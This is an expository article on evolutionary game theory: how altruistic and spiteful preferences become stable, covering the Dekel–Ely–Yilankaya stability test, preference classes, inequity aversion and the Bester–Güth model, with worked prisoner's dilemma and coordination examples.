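# Stability of pure equilibria when players care about each other's payoffs

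## Material payoffs, preferences and resistance to invasion

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members interact and then multiply at rates that depend on how well they did. In its original form, each member has a fixed way of acting, such as always fighting or always retreating. In a newer branch, the evolution of preferences, members have preferences instead. They choose what they like best in each situation, and their material payoffs determine whose preferences become more common. Those preferences can include altruism, a willingness to give something up to raise another's payoff, or spite, a willingness to do so to lower it.

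Suppose everyone in such a population takes the same action, and a few newcomers with different tastes arrive. They may do worse than the established members and vanish, or do better and spread, depending on the game, the tastes that can arise, and whether people can tell what sort of person they face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) points out that such evolution need not be biological and may be a cultural change in beliefs and norms. Economists rarely model reproduction and instead use the game's material payoff as the measure of evolutionary success, as Alger and Weibull explain in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (2018).

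### Two games and their equilibria

In a symmetric two-player game, both players have the same finite set of actions and the same material payoff function π(a, b), which is what a player receives from playing a against an opponent who plays b. A pure strategy is one action played with certainty. A mixed strategy picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities, and its payoff is the expected value of π.

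In the prisoner's dilemma each player either cooperates or defects. The entries are the material payoffs of the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 3.5 | 1 |

The two-convention game resembles choosing a side of the road to drive on, except that one side is better for everybody.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
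| Play A | 3 | 0 |
| Play B | 0 | 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. It is strict if a player who changes strategy alone always does worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting yields 3.5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it is strict. The two-convention game has two strict equilibria, one where both players choose A and one where both choose B. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses A with probability 2/5. Against such an opponent, A yields an expected payoff of 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 and B yields 2 × 3/5 = 1.2, so a player neither gains nor loses by changing strategy, and the equilibrium is not strict.

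The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price moved the question from a pair of players to a population in 1973. Let nearly everyone play x and a few mutants play y. Then x is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, for every y different from x, one of two things holds:

- π(x, x) > π(y, x), or
- π(x, x) = π(y, x) and π(x, y) > π(y, y).

When mutants are rare, players mostly meet incumbents, so whether a mutant strategy can invade depends on how it and the incumbent strategy x each do against x. If they do equally well, it depends on how each does against the mutant strategy. Therefore, every strategy that forms a strict Nash equilibrium with itself is evolutionarily stable, and every evolutionarily stable strategy forms a Nash equilibrium with itself.

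If a share ε of the population are mutants who play A and the rest play B, the incumbents earn 2(1 − ε) on average and the mutants earn 3ε. The incumbents earn more as long as ε is below 2/5, although everyone would be better off if the whole population played A. The mixed equilibrium does not resist invasion. Mutants who always play A earn 1.2 against the mixers, the same as the mixers earn against each other, but two mutants each earn 3 when they meet, while a mixer who meets a mutant still earns 1.2. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is evolutionarily stable and cooperation is not.

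Two further numbers describe what a game has to offer. Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, define the efficient payoff as the largest value of π(σ, σ) over all strategies σ, pure or mixed: the best that two players can do while both use the same strategy. The minmax value is

max over σ of min over τ of π(σ, τ),

the most that a player can secure whatever the opponent does. Equivalently, it is the level to which a hostile opponent can hold a player down.

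In the prisoner's dilemma the efficient outcome is mutual cooperation, with a payoff of 3. Mixing does not improve on this, because if both players cooperate with probability x, each averages 1 + 1.5x + 0.5x², which is largest at x = 1. The minmax value is 1, because defecting guarantees at least 1 and an opponent who defects allows no more. In the two-convention game the efficient outcome is that both play A, also with a payoff of 3. The minmax value is 1.2, which a player averages against any opponent by choosing A with probability 2/5. Neither pure action guarantees a positive payoff, since the opponent can choose the other one. A player who defects against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma gets 3.5, more than the efficient payoff, but no one in the two-convention game can get more than 3.

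### From actions to preferences

So far the competitors have been actions. We now give each player a subjective utility u(a, b), which the player tries to maximise and which may differ from the material payoff π(a, b). A preference type is a kind of player defined by such a function, and two functions that rank all prospects the same way define the same type. A player whose subjective utility equals the material payoff is a material maximiser, the selfish agent of economics textbooks.

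When players' preferences can differ from their material payoffs, whether a behaviour can last becomes two questions. The first is whether any player, with preferences taken as fixed, would rather act differently. No player would if the actions form a Nash equilibrium with u in place of π. The second is whether people with some preferences will earn more, materially, than people with others. Here u matters only through the behaviour it leads to.

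A population can be at a strict equilibrium in its members' subjective utilities and still be open to invasion by players who earn higher material payoffs. Suppose everyone in a population playing the prisoner's dilemma gets a subjective utility of 1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, whatever the other player does. Mutual cooperation is then a strict equilibrium in their subjective utilities. If a few material maximisers enter the population, they defect against everybody and get a material payoff of 3.5 from each cooperator they meet, while cooperators get 3 from one another. The cooperators dwindle even though they all still prefer to cooperate.

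Economists call this style of modelling the indirect evolutionary approach. Preferences determine behaviour, behaviour determines material payoffs, and material payoffs determine which preferences spread. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, contrasts this with the "direct" approach, in which selection works on the actions themselves. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari first formalised the indirect approach in a 1992 paper, which proposed to stop taking preferences as given and to imagine "an evolutionary process where preferences are determined as evolutionarily stable". They found that a taste for reciprocity could be evolutionarily stable in a simple two-player game where the players knew each other's preferences. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) studies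 people who answer harm with harm even when the damage is already done, with both complete and incomplete information. Güth and Hartmut Kliemt gave the approach its name in 1998. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) credits several forerunners of the idea, among them Gary Becker in 1976 and Robert Frank in 1987.

A small trust game shows the difference between the preferences that guide choice and the material payoffs that drive selection. In *From Teleology to Evolution*, Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt let a first player either keep out, which gives that player s and the second player 0, or trust. A trusted second player can reward the trust, which gives the first player 1 and the second r, or exploit it, which gives the first player 0 and the second 1. Both r and s lie between 0 and 1, so exploitation gives the second player the higher material payoff. A second player with a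 conscience, however, values exploitation at 1 − m instead of 1, and rewards trust once m exceeds 1 − r. Selection depends only on material payoffs, so m affects it only through her choice. Each time she is trusted, such a conscience lowers her material payoff by 1 − r. But if first players can recognise a conscience, they trust only second players who have one, who then earn r while the others earn 0.

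Spite, like concern for others, can raise a player's material payoff. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives an example in which two people fish in the same lake. A player who puts in effort x against an opponent's effort y receives a material payoff of (10 − y/2)x − x², so each player's effort lowers the return on the other's. Two material maximisers each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. Suppose one of them instead faces a spiteful player, whose subjective utility is her own payoff minus half of her opponent's. She fishes harder, at about 4.52. If the maximiser observes her preferences, he cuts back to about 3.87, because her extra effort lowers his marginal return. She earns roughly 16.02 and he earns about 14.98. Her payoff is only slightly above the 16 that maximisers earn against each other, but that is enough for her type to spread while it is rare in a population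 of maximisers.

Both examples assume that people play an equilibrium given their preferences. Alger and Weibull report the usual justification, which is that behaviour adapts much faster than preferences, so people adjust to whom they meet well before the shares of the types change noticeably. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) applies the same approach to all classes of two-person, two-strategy games under perfect information and derives lasting cooperation from it.

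### When a configuration is stable

Early models allowed only a narrow family of preferences, often described by a single number such as m. In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya allowed every possible utility function over pairs of actions, which required a notion of stability general enough to cover them all. Herold and Kuzmics kept almost all of this model when they extended it to preferences that also depend on who the opponent is.

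The object under test is a configuration, which has two parts. One is a distribution μ of preference types, giving each type's share of the population. The other is a rule b for how each type plays against each type it meets. The rule must be an equilibrium: every type does what is best by its own subjective utility, given what the others do. Chance decides who meets whom. When players can see each other's types, the average material payoff of a type θ is

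Π(θ) = Σ μ(θ′) · π(b(θ against θ′), b(θ′ against θ)),

where the sum runs over all types θ′ in the population. A population of identical players is the simplest configuration, with a single type and a single term in the sum.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's test then has four steps.

1. Check that the configuration is balanced, meaning that all types present earn the same material payoff. If they do not, the population is already changing before anyone new arrives.
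2. Let a new type enter with a small share ε, while the incumbents keep their proportions within the remaining 1 − ε.
3. Find the equilibria of the enlarged population in which the incumbents treat one another exactly as they did before. Nothing restricts in advance how incumbents and entrants treat each other, or how entrants behave among themselves, as long as all of them follow their own preferences.
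4. Compare material payoffs. The configuration is stable if, for any type that might enter in a small enough share, the entrants earn no more than the incumbents in any of these equilibria.

The third step excludes sudden changes unrelated to the entrants. For example, suppose material maximisers all play B in the two-convention game. After a few strangers arrive, it would be an equilibrium for every incumbent to play A with other incumbents, but this was already an equilibrium before the strangers arrived, so a switch to it would not show whether they can invade.

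Under the fourth step, a configuration is unstable if the entrants earn more than the incumbents in even one equilibrium, however badly they would do in the others. A tie does not make it unstable, so entrants who behave just like the incumbents can remain and even drift upward in number. Alger and Weibull's survey uses a stricter definition than Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's, requiring incumbents to earn strictly more than entrants in every equilibrium.

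The contented cooperators of the prisoner's dilemma fail the test. They are all of one type, so balance is automatic. But when material maximisers enter with share ε, the cooperators earn 3(1 − ε) and the entrants earn 3.5(1 − ε) + ε, which is more for every ε. The configuration is therefore unstable. Mutual cooperation could still be stable, because some other type might cooperate with its own kind and respond differently to a defector. An outcome is stable if at least one stable configuration produces it, so proving a pure outcome unstable means showing that no configuration that produces it is stable, whatever mix of types it contains.

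One configuration that passes is a population of material maximisers who all play A in the two-convention game, where the two players in a pair always receive the same amount. Let v be what each gets when an incumbent meets an entrant, and w what each gets when two entrants meet. The incumbents average 3(1 − ε) + vε and the entrants v(1 − ε) + wε. Since w cannot exceed 3, the incumbents' advantage is at least (3 − v)(1 − 2ε), which is never negative while the entrants' share ε is below one half. This argument holds whatever the entrants prefer. It does not carry over to a population that plays B, because there the incumbents earn 2 and a pair of entrants could earn 3. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's theorems address the general question of which pure outcomes survive every possible entrant.

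The calculations so far assumed that players always see each other's types. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya treat this as the case p = 1 of a parameter p, called observability. Before acting, each player independently learns the opponent's preference type with probability p and otherwise knows only how common each type is. Both players are therefore informed with probability p², and neither is with probability (1 − p)². A player who sees the opponent's type learns the opponent's preferences but must still infer the opponent's action from them. When p is below 1, an uninformed incumbent must allow for the chance of facing an entrant, and so may have to play slightly differently even against other incumbents. The third step of the test then admits equilibria in which the overall pattern of play stays close to the old one without matching it exactly.

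Alger's lake example shows how much can depend on p. The spiteful player gained because her opponent recognised her spite and reduced his effort. If he cannot distinguish her from other players and keeps his effort at 4, her preferences lead her to choose an effort of 4.5. She then earns 15.75, less than the 16 that maximisers earn when they play each other.

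## Writing concern for the other player as a utility function

The spiteful fisher's subjective utility was her own payoff minus half of her opponent's. In a game with finitely many actions, any such formula can be written as a table with one number for each pair of actions. For example, a player in the prisoner's dilemma might have a subjective utility equal to her own payoff plus a quarter of her opponent's. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so it is worth 3 + 3/4 = 3.75 to her. If she cooperates and her opponent defects, she gets 0 and he gets 3.5, so the outcome is worth 3.5/4 = 0.875 to her.

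| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3.75 | 0.875 |
| Defect | 3.5 | 1.25 |

A player who cares only about her own material payoff always defects in this game. If she also cares about the other player's payoff to the degree assumed here, she prefers to cooperate with a cooperator, for a utility of 3.75 rather than 3.5, and to defect against a defector, for 1.25 rather than 0.875.

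The numbers in the table need not come from a formula. They can also describe someone who enjoys doing the opposite of what others do. All such preferences are outcome-based, meaning that they depend on the two actions and on nothing else about the opponent.

### Five classes of player

Many different tables lead to the same behaviour. Add 10 to both numbers in the left column above, and the player becomes delighted whenever her opponent cooperates. She still acts as before, because her own choice moves her between rows and never between columns. Multiplying the whole table by a positive number changes nothing either. With two actions A and B, all that matters is how much better A is than B against each of the opponent's actions:

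Δ(A) = u(A, A) − u(B, A) and Δ(B) = u(A, B) − u(B, B).

Let Δ(A) and Δ(B) be a player's utility gain from playing A instead of B when the opponent plays A and B, respectively. If the opponent plays A with probability x, the player prefers A when x·Δ(A) + (1 − x)·Δ(B) is positive. If this expression has the same sign for two players at every x, they have the same best replies and can take part in the same equilibria. Selection therefore cannot favor one over the other, and for two-action games Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya can work with five classes of preferences.

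| Class | Best reply to A | Best reply to B |
|---|---|---|
| A always best | A | A |
| B always best | B | B |
| Matching (AB, with threshold α) | A | B |
| Doing the opposite (BA, with threshold α) | B | A |
| Indifferent | either | either |

The threshold α = Δ(B) / (Δ(B) − Δ(A)) is the probability of the opponent playing A at which the player is indifferent between her two actions. An AB player chooses A when she thinks the opponent will play A with probability above α, and a BA player chooses A when she thinks that probability is below α. A player who is indifferent against only one of the opponent's actions has a threshold of 0 or 1, which is equivalent to having a weakly best action.

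If A denotes cooperation, the player in the table has Δ(A) = 0.25 and Δ(B) = −0.375, so her threshold is 0.6. A material maximiser's class depends on the game. He always prefers B in the prisoner's dilemma, but he is an AB player with a threshold of 2/5 in the two-convention game.

The contented cooperators who lost to material maximisers were players for whom A is always best. AB players can also sustain mutual cooperation, and they do better against maximisers if they recognise them. They then defect against the maximisers, who earn 1 in every encounter, while AB players still earn 3 from one another. It is harder to determine whether AB players can resist every other kind of entrant.

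### A fixed weight on the other's payoff

The simplest formula is fixed-weight altruism or spite, in which subjective utility is one's own payoff plus w times the opponent's. Let a be the material payoff from mutual cooperation, b the lone cooperator's, c the lone defector's and d the payoff from mutual defection. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields a utility of a + wa and defecting yields c + wb. Against a defector, cooperating yields b + wc and defecting yields d + wd. Rearranging gives two conditions:

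- Cooperation is a best reply to cooperation when w(a − b) ≥ c − a.
- Cooperation is a best reply to defection when w(c − d) ≥ d − b.

The right side is the payoff the player gives up by cooperating, and the left side is the opponent's gain multiplied by the weight. In the running dilemma, a player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 0.5 and raises her opponent's payoff by 3, so she needs a weight of at least 1/6 to cooperate. If she cooperates with a defector, she gives up 1 and raises his payoff by 2.5, so she needs a weight of at least 0.4. Below 1/6 she always defects, and above 0.4 she always cooperates. Between these weights she is an AB player, who cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both strict equilibria between two AB players. An AB player's threshold falls from 1 to 0 as her weight rises from 1/6 to 0.4, because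 a more altruistic player needs less assurance that her opponent will cooperate.

This conditional cooperation depends on the payoffs. Suppose the lone defector's payoff c rises from 3.5 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same. Cooperating with a cooperator now lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 3, so the required weight is 2/3. Cooperating with a defector lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 4, so a weight of 1/4 is enough. An altruist with a weight between 1/4 and 2/3 therefore cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, and the only pure equilibria between two such players have one cooperating and the other defecting. With these payoffs, no fixed weight makes a player cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

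The two cases differ in whether defecting gains more against a cooperator or against a defector. Let m = a − d be the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection. The two required weights are (c − a)/(d − b + m) and (d − b)/(c − a + m), and the first is smaller exactly when c − a is smaller than d − b. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (Milchtaich, 2012) describes games that meet this condition as having strategic complementarity, meaning that an action becomes more attractive as the opponent becomes more likely to take it. In games with strategic substitutability, it becomes less attractive. A prisoner's dilemma can have either property.

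At the borderline, c = 4, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the opponent's by 3. Both required weights are then 1/3, and players switch directly from always defecting to always cooperating. Biologists usually encounter the problem in this form. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping a relative when relatedness exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit, which is 1/3 here. Full siblings (relatedness 1/2) would therefore help each other, but half-siblings (1/4) would not.

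If c exceeds 6, even a player who values her opponent's payoff as highly as her own will defect against a cooperator, because with b = 0 the two players' total payoff is larger when one exploits the other than when both cooperate.

In the two-convention game both players always receive the same amount, so a player with weight w has a subjective utility of (1 + w) times her material payoff. When w is above −1, this is a positive multiple, so her best replies and the pure equilibria are the same as under material payoffs. At −1 she is indifferent, and below −1 she does the opposite of her opponent. No value of w describes a player who insists on A whatever the other does, although that is a valid preference type.

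### Caring about the other's utility

It may seem more natural to care about how satisfied the other person is than about what that person receives. Suppose player 1's utility is her own payoff plus k times player 2's utility, and player 2's is his own payoff plus m times hers:

U₁ = π₁ + kU₂ and U₂ = π₂ + mU₁.

Her satisfaction now depends on his, which depends on hers. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

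U₁ = (π₁ + kπ₂) / (1 − km).

If k and m both lie strictly between −1 and 1, the divisor is positive. Dividing by it rescales her utility without changing how she ranks outcomes, so against a known opponent she behaves exactly like a player who puts weight k on his payoff, whatever his own weight m is.

With larger weights, the feedback can reverse people's preferences over payoffs. If k and m are both 2, the formula gives U₁ = −(π₁ + 2π₂)/3, so two people devoted to each other's happiness would prefer that both be poorer. If km equals 1, the equations have no solution for most payoffs. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom 1999) examines when systems of this kind lead to unique utilities over what people receive. With three or more people, the feedback also changes the weights. If each of three people puts a weight of 1/4 on each of the others' utilities, the effective weight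 on each of the others' payoffs is 1/3.

In Ray and Vohra's *Games of Love and Hate*, a player's payoff depends on her own action and on other players' payoffs, but not directly on what the others do. Ray and Vohra restrict these payoff systems enough to obtain an ordinary game, then prove that every equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. The prisoner's dilemma is not one of these games, because an opponent's defection directly reduces a player's payoff.

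### Weights that vary

Fixed weights do not easily explain some well-known experiments. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, report that responders reject offers below a fifth of the money with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6. Spite would explain this, since a responder with a weight of −1/3 on the proposer's payoff rejects any share below a quarter. But many people also give money away when the recipient has no power to refuse, which a spiteful person would never do. For this reason, Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, finds constant spite an unsatisfactory explanation.

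Fehr and Schmidt's own answer, which they first proposed in 1999, is inequity aversion. For two players it takes the form

u = own payoff − e × (amount by which one is behind) − g × (amount by which one is ahead),

where g lies between 0 and 1 and e is at least as large as g, so that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. Someone who is ahead puts positive weight on the other's payoff, and someone who is behind puts negative weight on it. A person with e = 1 and g = 0.6 rejects any share below a third in the ultimatum game, and gives away half when free to dictate the split.

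In the running dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection involve no inequality, so their utilities remain 3 and 1. The lone defector is ahead by 3.5 and has a utility of 3.5 − 3.5g. The lone cooperator is behind by the same amount and has a utility of −3.5e. An inequity-averse player therefore cooperates with a cooperator if g is at least 1/7, or at least 0.4 when c is 5. She never cooperates with a defector, whatever the values of g and e. Inequity aversion thus produces conditional cooperation in this game, which no fixed weight could do. It has no effect in the two-convention game, because the players' payoffs are always equal.

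Other formulas weight the other player's payoff differently. In one by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, which Fehr and Schmidt also describe, the weight is always positive but smaller when the other player is ahead. A player with these weights never gives up any of their own payoff to hurt someone, so Charness and Rabin add a separate motive to account for retaliation.

A player might also care about what the opponent does, whoever ends up ahead. Segal and Sobel (1999), in *Tit for Tat*, asked what someone's choices must be like for a weight of this kind to describe them. They hold the opponent's strategy fixed, let the player rank her own strategies, mixed ones included, and impose four conditions:

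- **Continuity:** small changes in the strategies do not abruptly reverse a strict preference.
- **Independence:** if she prefers one strategy to another, she still does after mixing each with the same third strategy in the same proportions.
- **Expected utility:** each player's selfish preferences over uncertain outcomes have an expected-utility form.
- **Self-interest:** between two strategies that leave the opponent equally well off, she prefers the one that gives her more.

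Her ranking then has the form "own payoff plus a weight times the opponent's payoff", where payoffs stand for selfish utilities. This follows from plotting each of her strategies as a point, with her own payoff on one axis and the opponent's on the other. Independence makes her indifference curves parallel straight lines, whose slope gives the weight, and self-interest means that her own payoff counts positively. But none of the four conditions connects the slope when the opponent cooperates with the slope when he defects, so the weight can differ between the two cases. Segal and Sobel rely here on a theorem that John Harsanyi used to derive a weighted sum of individual utilities as a measure of social welfare.

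In the running dilemma, conditional cooperation requires a player to put a weight of at least 1/6 on a cooperator's payoff and at most 0.4 on a defector's. With c = 5, these limits become at least 2/3 and at most 1/4, so the player must use different weights for cooperators and defectors.

Further conditions make the weight rise with how nicely the opponent behaves. Segal and Sobel's measures of niceness include the highest and the lowest payoff that his strategy leaves open to the player. Cooperation is nicer than defection by either measure. The most distinctive of the extra conditions, reciprocal altruism, applies when a player faces the same two payoff combinations in two situations. If she is indifferent between the combinations in one situation, and the opponent behaves more nicely in the other, she must prefer the combination that is better for him in that second situation. Segal and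 Sobel point out that this condition rarely has any effect when a player has only two actions. Her options then lie on a single line in the diagram, and her choices do not determine the weight. For example, someone who cooperates with cooperators in the running dilemma might give their payoffs a weight of 0.2 or 0.9.

A table can still hold the players' utilities for pure actions when the weight depends on the opponent's action, but not when it also depends on what people expected. Sobel gives the example of a couple choosing between a fight and an opera. If both go to the fight, he gets 2 and she gets 1; if both go to the opera, he gets 1 and she gets 2; if they go to different places, both get nothing. Each puts a weight of 0.8 on the other's payoff when expecting to end up together, and −0.8 when expecting to end up apart.

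Suppose both expect him to go to the fight and her to the opera. If he joins her after all, his utility is 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, so he stays away. The same calculation keeps her away, so failing to meet is an equilibrium. If the weight depended on where they actually went, joining her would give him 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6, and the equilibrium would disappear. When the weight depends on expectations, his utility from both being at the opera depends on whether he was expected there, so no single entry in a payoff table can represent it. Rabin's 1993 model of fairness has this dependence on expectations. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's types exclude it, and they also exclude people whose weight depends on the opponent's own preferences, as in David Levine's model.

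### When more altruism makes everyone poorer

Milchtaich shows that even in a symmetric two-player game, players who care a little more about each other need not all end up better off, and that whether they do depends on the stability of the equilibrium. Stability here is a property of a strategy when everyone has the same preferences, so it differs from the stability of a configuration against new preference types. A strategy y is stable if, for every nearby strategy x, a player loses on average by switching from y to x, giving equal weight to the case where the opponent still plays y and the case where the opponent has already switched to x. It is definitely unstable if the player gains on average instead. In games with finitely many actions, the stable strategies are exactly the evolutionarily stable ones, defined with subjective utilities instead of material payoffs.

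Milchtaich proves that when the common weight w rises gradually and the equilibrium strategy changes continuously with it, material payoffs rise if the strategies along the way are stable and fall if they are definitely unstable. If the strategies are neither, payoffs can rise or fall.

A short calculation shows where the result comes from. Let y be the equilibrium strategy at weight w and x the one at a higher weight w′, both weights lying between −1 and 1. Write P for π(x, x) − π(y, y), the change in everyone's material payoff, and Q for π(x, y) − π(y, x). If each strategy is stable against the other at its own weight, then

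(1 + w)P + (1 − w)Q < 0 and (1 + w′)P + (1 − w′)Q > 0.

Dividing the first inequality by 1 − w and the second by 1 − w′ gives Q the same coefficient in both. Since (1 + w)/(1 − w) increases with w, both inequalities can hold only if P is positive. If both strategies are definitely unstable, the inequalities reverse and P is negative.

In the prisoner's dilemma, greater altruism can lower or raise the players' payoffs. In the running version, two players with the same weight between 1/6 and 0.4 have a mixed equilibrium in which each cooperates with a probability equal to their common threshold. More altruistic players have lower thresholds, so they cooperate less, and each player's average payoff falls from about 2.60 at a weight of 0.2 to 1.65 at 0.3. But this equilibrium is definitely unstable, because if either player becomes slightly more likely to cooperate, the other wants to cooperate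 for certain. With c = 5 and a weight between 1/4 and 2/3, the symmetric mixed equilibrium is stable, and greater altruism raises each player's average payoff, from about 1.44 at a weight of 0.3 to 2.56 at 0.5.

At a strict pure equilibrium, everyone keeps playing the same action after a small change in the weight. Material payoffs change only when the weight crosses one of the thresholds and people switch actions. The theorem does not determine whether two conditional cooperators will cooperate or defect.

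Milchtaich finds the same pattern between two firms that choose how much to produce. For one demand curve, the firms have a stable equilibrium with low output and an unstable one with high output. A little concern for each other's profit raises profits at the stable equilibrium and lowers them at the unstable one, where the firms would gain from mild mutual spite. The earlier *Comparative statics of games between relatives* (2006) shows that if greater relatedness lowers the fitness of both relatives, their strategies cannot be evolutionarily stable, so such cases are unlikely in nature.

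Milchtaich compares societies whose members all share one weight, and does not consider how altruists or spiteful people fare against others in the same population. In the fishing example, if both fishers subtract half of the other's payoff from their own, each puts in an effort of about 4.44 and earns 14.81, less than two material maximisers would. But a lone spiteful fisher gains from her spite when the other fisher is a maximiser who recognises it. Helmut Bester and Werner Güth studied which weights spread when people with different weights meet.

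## A fixed weight on the other's payoff: the Bester–Güth model

In the model of Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, two players each choose how much to do, on a continuous scale that starts at zero. If player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, their material payoffs are

π₁ = x(ky + m − x) and π₂ = y(kx + m − y),

where m is positive and k lies between −1 and 1. The number k measures how each player's action affects the return on the other's. If it is positive, each player benefits when the other does more and then wants to do more as well, so the actions are strategic complements. If it is negative, each player is harmed when the other does more and responds by doing less, so they are strategic substitutes. Alger's lake is the case k = −1/2 and m = 10.

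Two firms that sell similar products and have no costs can be in either situation. If they compete on price, x is a firm's price and the bracket is the amount it sells. That amount rises when its rival charges more, so k is positive. If they compete on quantity, x is the amount a firm sells and the bracket is the price it gets. That price falls when its rival sells more, so k is negative.

Player 1 puts a fixed weight w on player 2's payoff, player 2 puts a fixed weight v on player 1's, and both players know both weights before they act. Bester and Güth put a share a on a player's own payoff and 1 − a on the other's, which gives the same preferences when w = (1 − a)/a. According to 鵜野's review of their paper in *選好ベースの進化ゲーム*, they let a range from 1/2 to 1, so w ranges from 1 (equal concern for both players) down to 0 (selfishness).

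### From weights to material payoffs

If player 1 does slightly more, her own payoff changes at the rate ky + m − 2x and her opponent's at the rate ky. Her utility is highest where the first rate plus w times the second is zero. This gives her best reply, and player 2's follows in the same way:

x = [m + k(1 + w)y] / 2 and y = [m + k(1 + v)x] / 2.

An altruist therefore does more than a selfish player when her activity helps the other player, and less when it harms him. The two best replies meet at

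x* = m[2 + k(1 + w)] / [4 − k²(1 + w)(1 + v)],

and y* is the same expression with w and v exchanged in the numerator. For weights between −1 and 1, this is the only equilibrium.

Player 1's material payoff at this equilibrium depends only on the two weights. Write it as R(w, v). Since ky + m − 2x equals −wky at her best reply, the payoff simplifies to

R(w, v) = x*(x* − wky*).

When two players share the same weight, raising it from 0 to 1 raises both of their material payoffs, and at 1 they reach the efficient outcome. But when their weights differ, the more altruistic player earns less than her partner. The gap between them is

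π₁ − π₂ = (x − y)(m − x − y).

Let player 1 be the more altruistic player. If k is positive, she does more than her partner and their actions add up to more than m. If k is negative, she does less than he does and their actions add up to less than m. The product is negative in both cases.

Altruists can still spread in a large population, because what matters is how a rare altruist's payoff compares with that of the selfish incumbents, who mostly meet one another. She may earn less than her selfish partner but more than selfish players each earn when they meet.

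### What makes a weight stable

Bester and Güth treat the weights as strategies in a game with payoff R. A weight w* is stable if it is an evolutionarily stable strategy of that game. This means that R(w*, w*) is at least R(w, w*) for every other permitted weight w, and if the two are equal, R(w*, w) exceeds R(w, w).

This test is easier to pass than Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's in that the only possible entrants are people with some other permitted weight. It is also stricter, because entrants who tie with the incumbents when meeting them must do worse when meeting each other. Each pair of weights has only one equilibrium, so there is no question of which one an entrant and an incumbent will play.

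To find the stable weight, suppose that everyone has weight v and one entrant has weight w. The incumbent she meets plays a best reply to her, and her weight determines what he replies to. If a slightly different weight leads her to raise x by a small amount, he changes y by k(1 + v)/2 times that amount. This affects her material payoff in two ways. The direct effect of her own action is ky + m − 2x, which equals −wky. The indirect effect, through his response, is kx multiplied by k(1 + v)/2. Her weight is the best one available when the two effects cancel:

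wky = k²(1 + v)x / 2.

In a stable population, the best weight for an entrant is the one that everyone already has, so w = v and x = y. Dividing both sides by kx leaves w = k(1 + w)/2, which gives

w* = k / (2 − k).

The stable weight is therefore positive when actions are complements and negative when they are substitutes, and it approaches 1 as k does.

A visible weight works as a commitment. With k positive, a selfish player would gain if her opponent expected her to do more than is in her interest, because he would then do more too. A promise would not convince him, because once he has chosen, she would rather do less. An altruist does not need to promise, because she wants to do more and her opponent knows it. Her best weight against a selfish opponent leads her to the same action that a selfish player would take if she moved first and he responded. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz,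 Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 work on the value of commitment, and notes that Robert Frank made a similar argument about emotions.

As in the lake example, the advantage disappears if the opponent cannot see the weight. 鵜野 points out that this kind of altruism should therefore occur mainly among relatives and close friends, because they know each other well, not because they share genes.

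### Two worked cases

When m = 1, the stable weight is 1/3 in a game with complements (k = 1/2) and −1/5 in a game with substitutes (k = −1/2).

| | Action, k = 1/2 | Payoff, k = 1/2 | Action, k = −1/2 | Payoff, k = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players selfish | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.400 | 0.160 |
| Both at the stable weight | 0.750 | 0.469 | 0.417 | 0.156 |
| Efficient outcome | 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 |

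With k = 1/2, the best weight for a lone altruist among selfish players is about 0.26. She chooses 0.714, and her selfish partner responds by raising his action from 0.667 to 0.679. She earns 0.446, which is less than his 0.460 but more than the 0.444 that selfish players earn with each other, so her type spreads.

Once everyone puts a weight of 1/3 on the other's payoff, a selfish entrant fails for a similar reason. He earns 0.465 against an altruist, who earns 0.446, but altruists mostly meet each other and then earn 0.469.

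Altruism stops rising before it reaches the efficient level. In a population where everyone has a weight of 1, each player earns 0.5, but a selfish entrant earns 0.510. At this weight, altruists give up more than they gain from their partners' responses.

With k = −1/2, spite spreads even though it eventually lowers everyone's payoff. Selfish players earn 0.16 each when they play each other. A player with a weight of −0.2 earns 0.1607 against a selfish opponent, who does less when he sees that she will do more. Once everyone is spiteful, each player earns only 0.1563. Selfishness still cannot return, because a selfish entrant earns 0.1558 against spiteful players. On Alger's lake, where payoffs are a hundred times larger, two fishers with the stable weight earn about 15.6 each, while two selfish fishers earn 16 each.

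### Complements matter more than benefits

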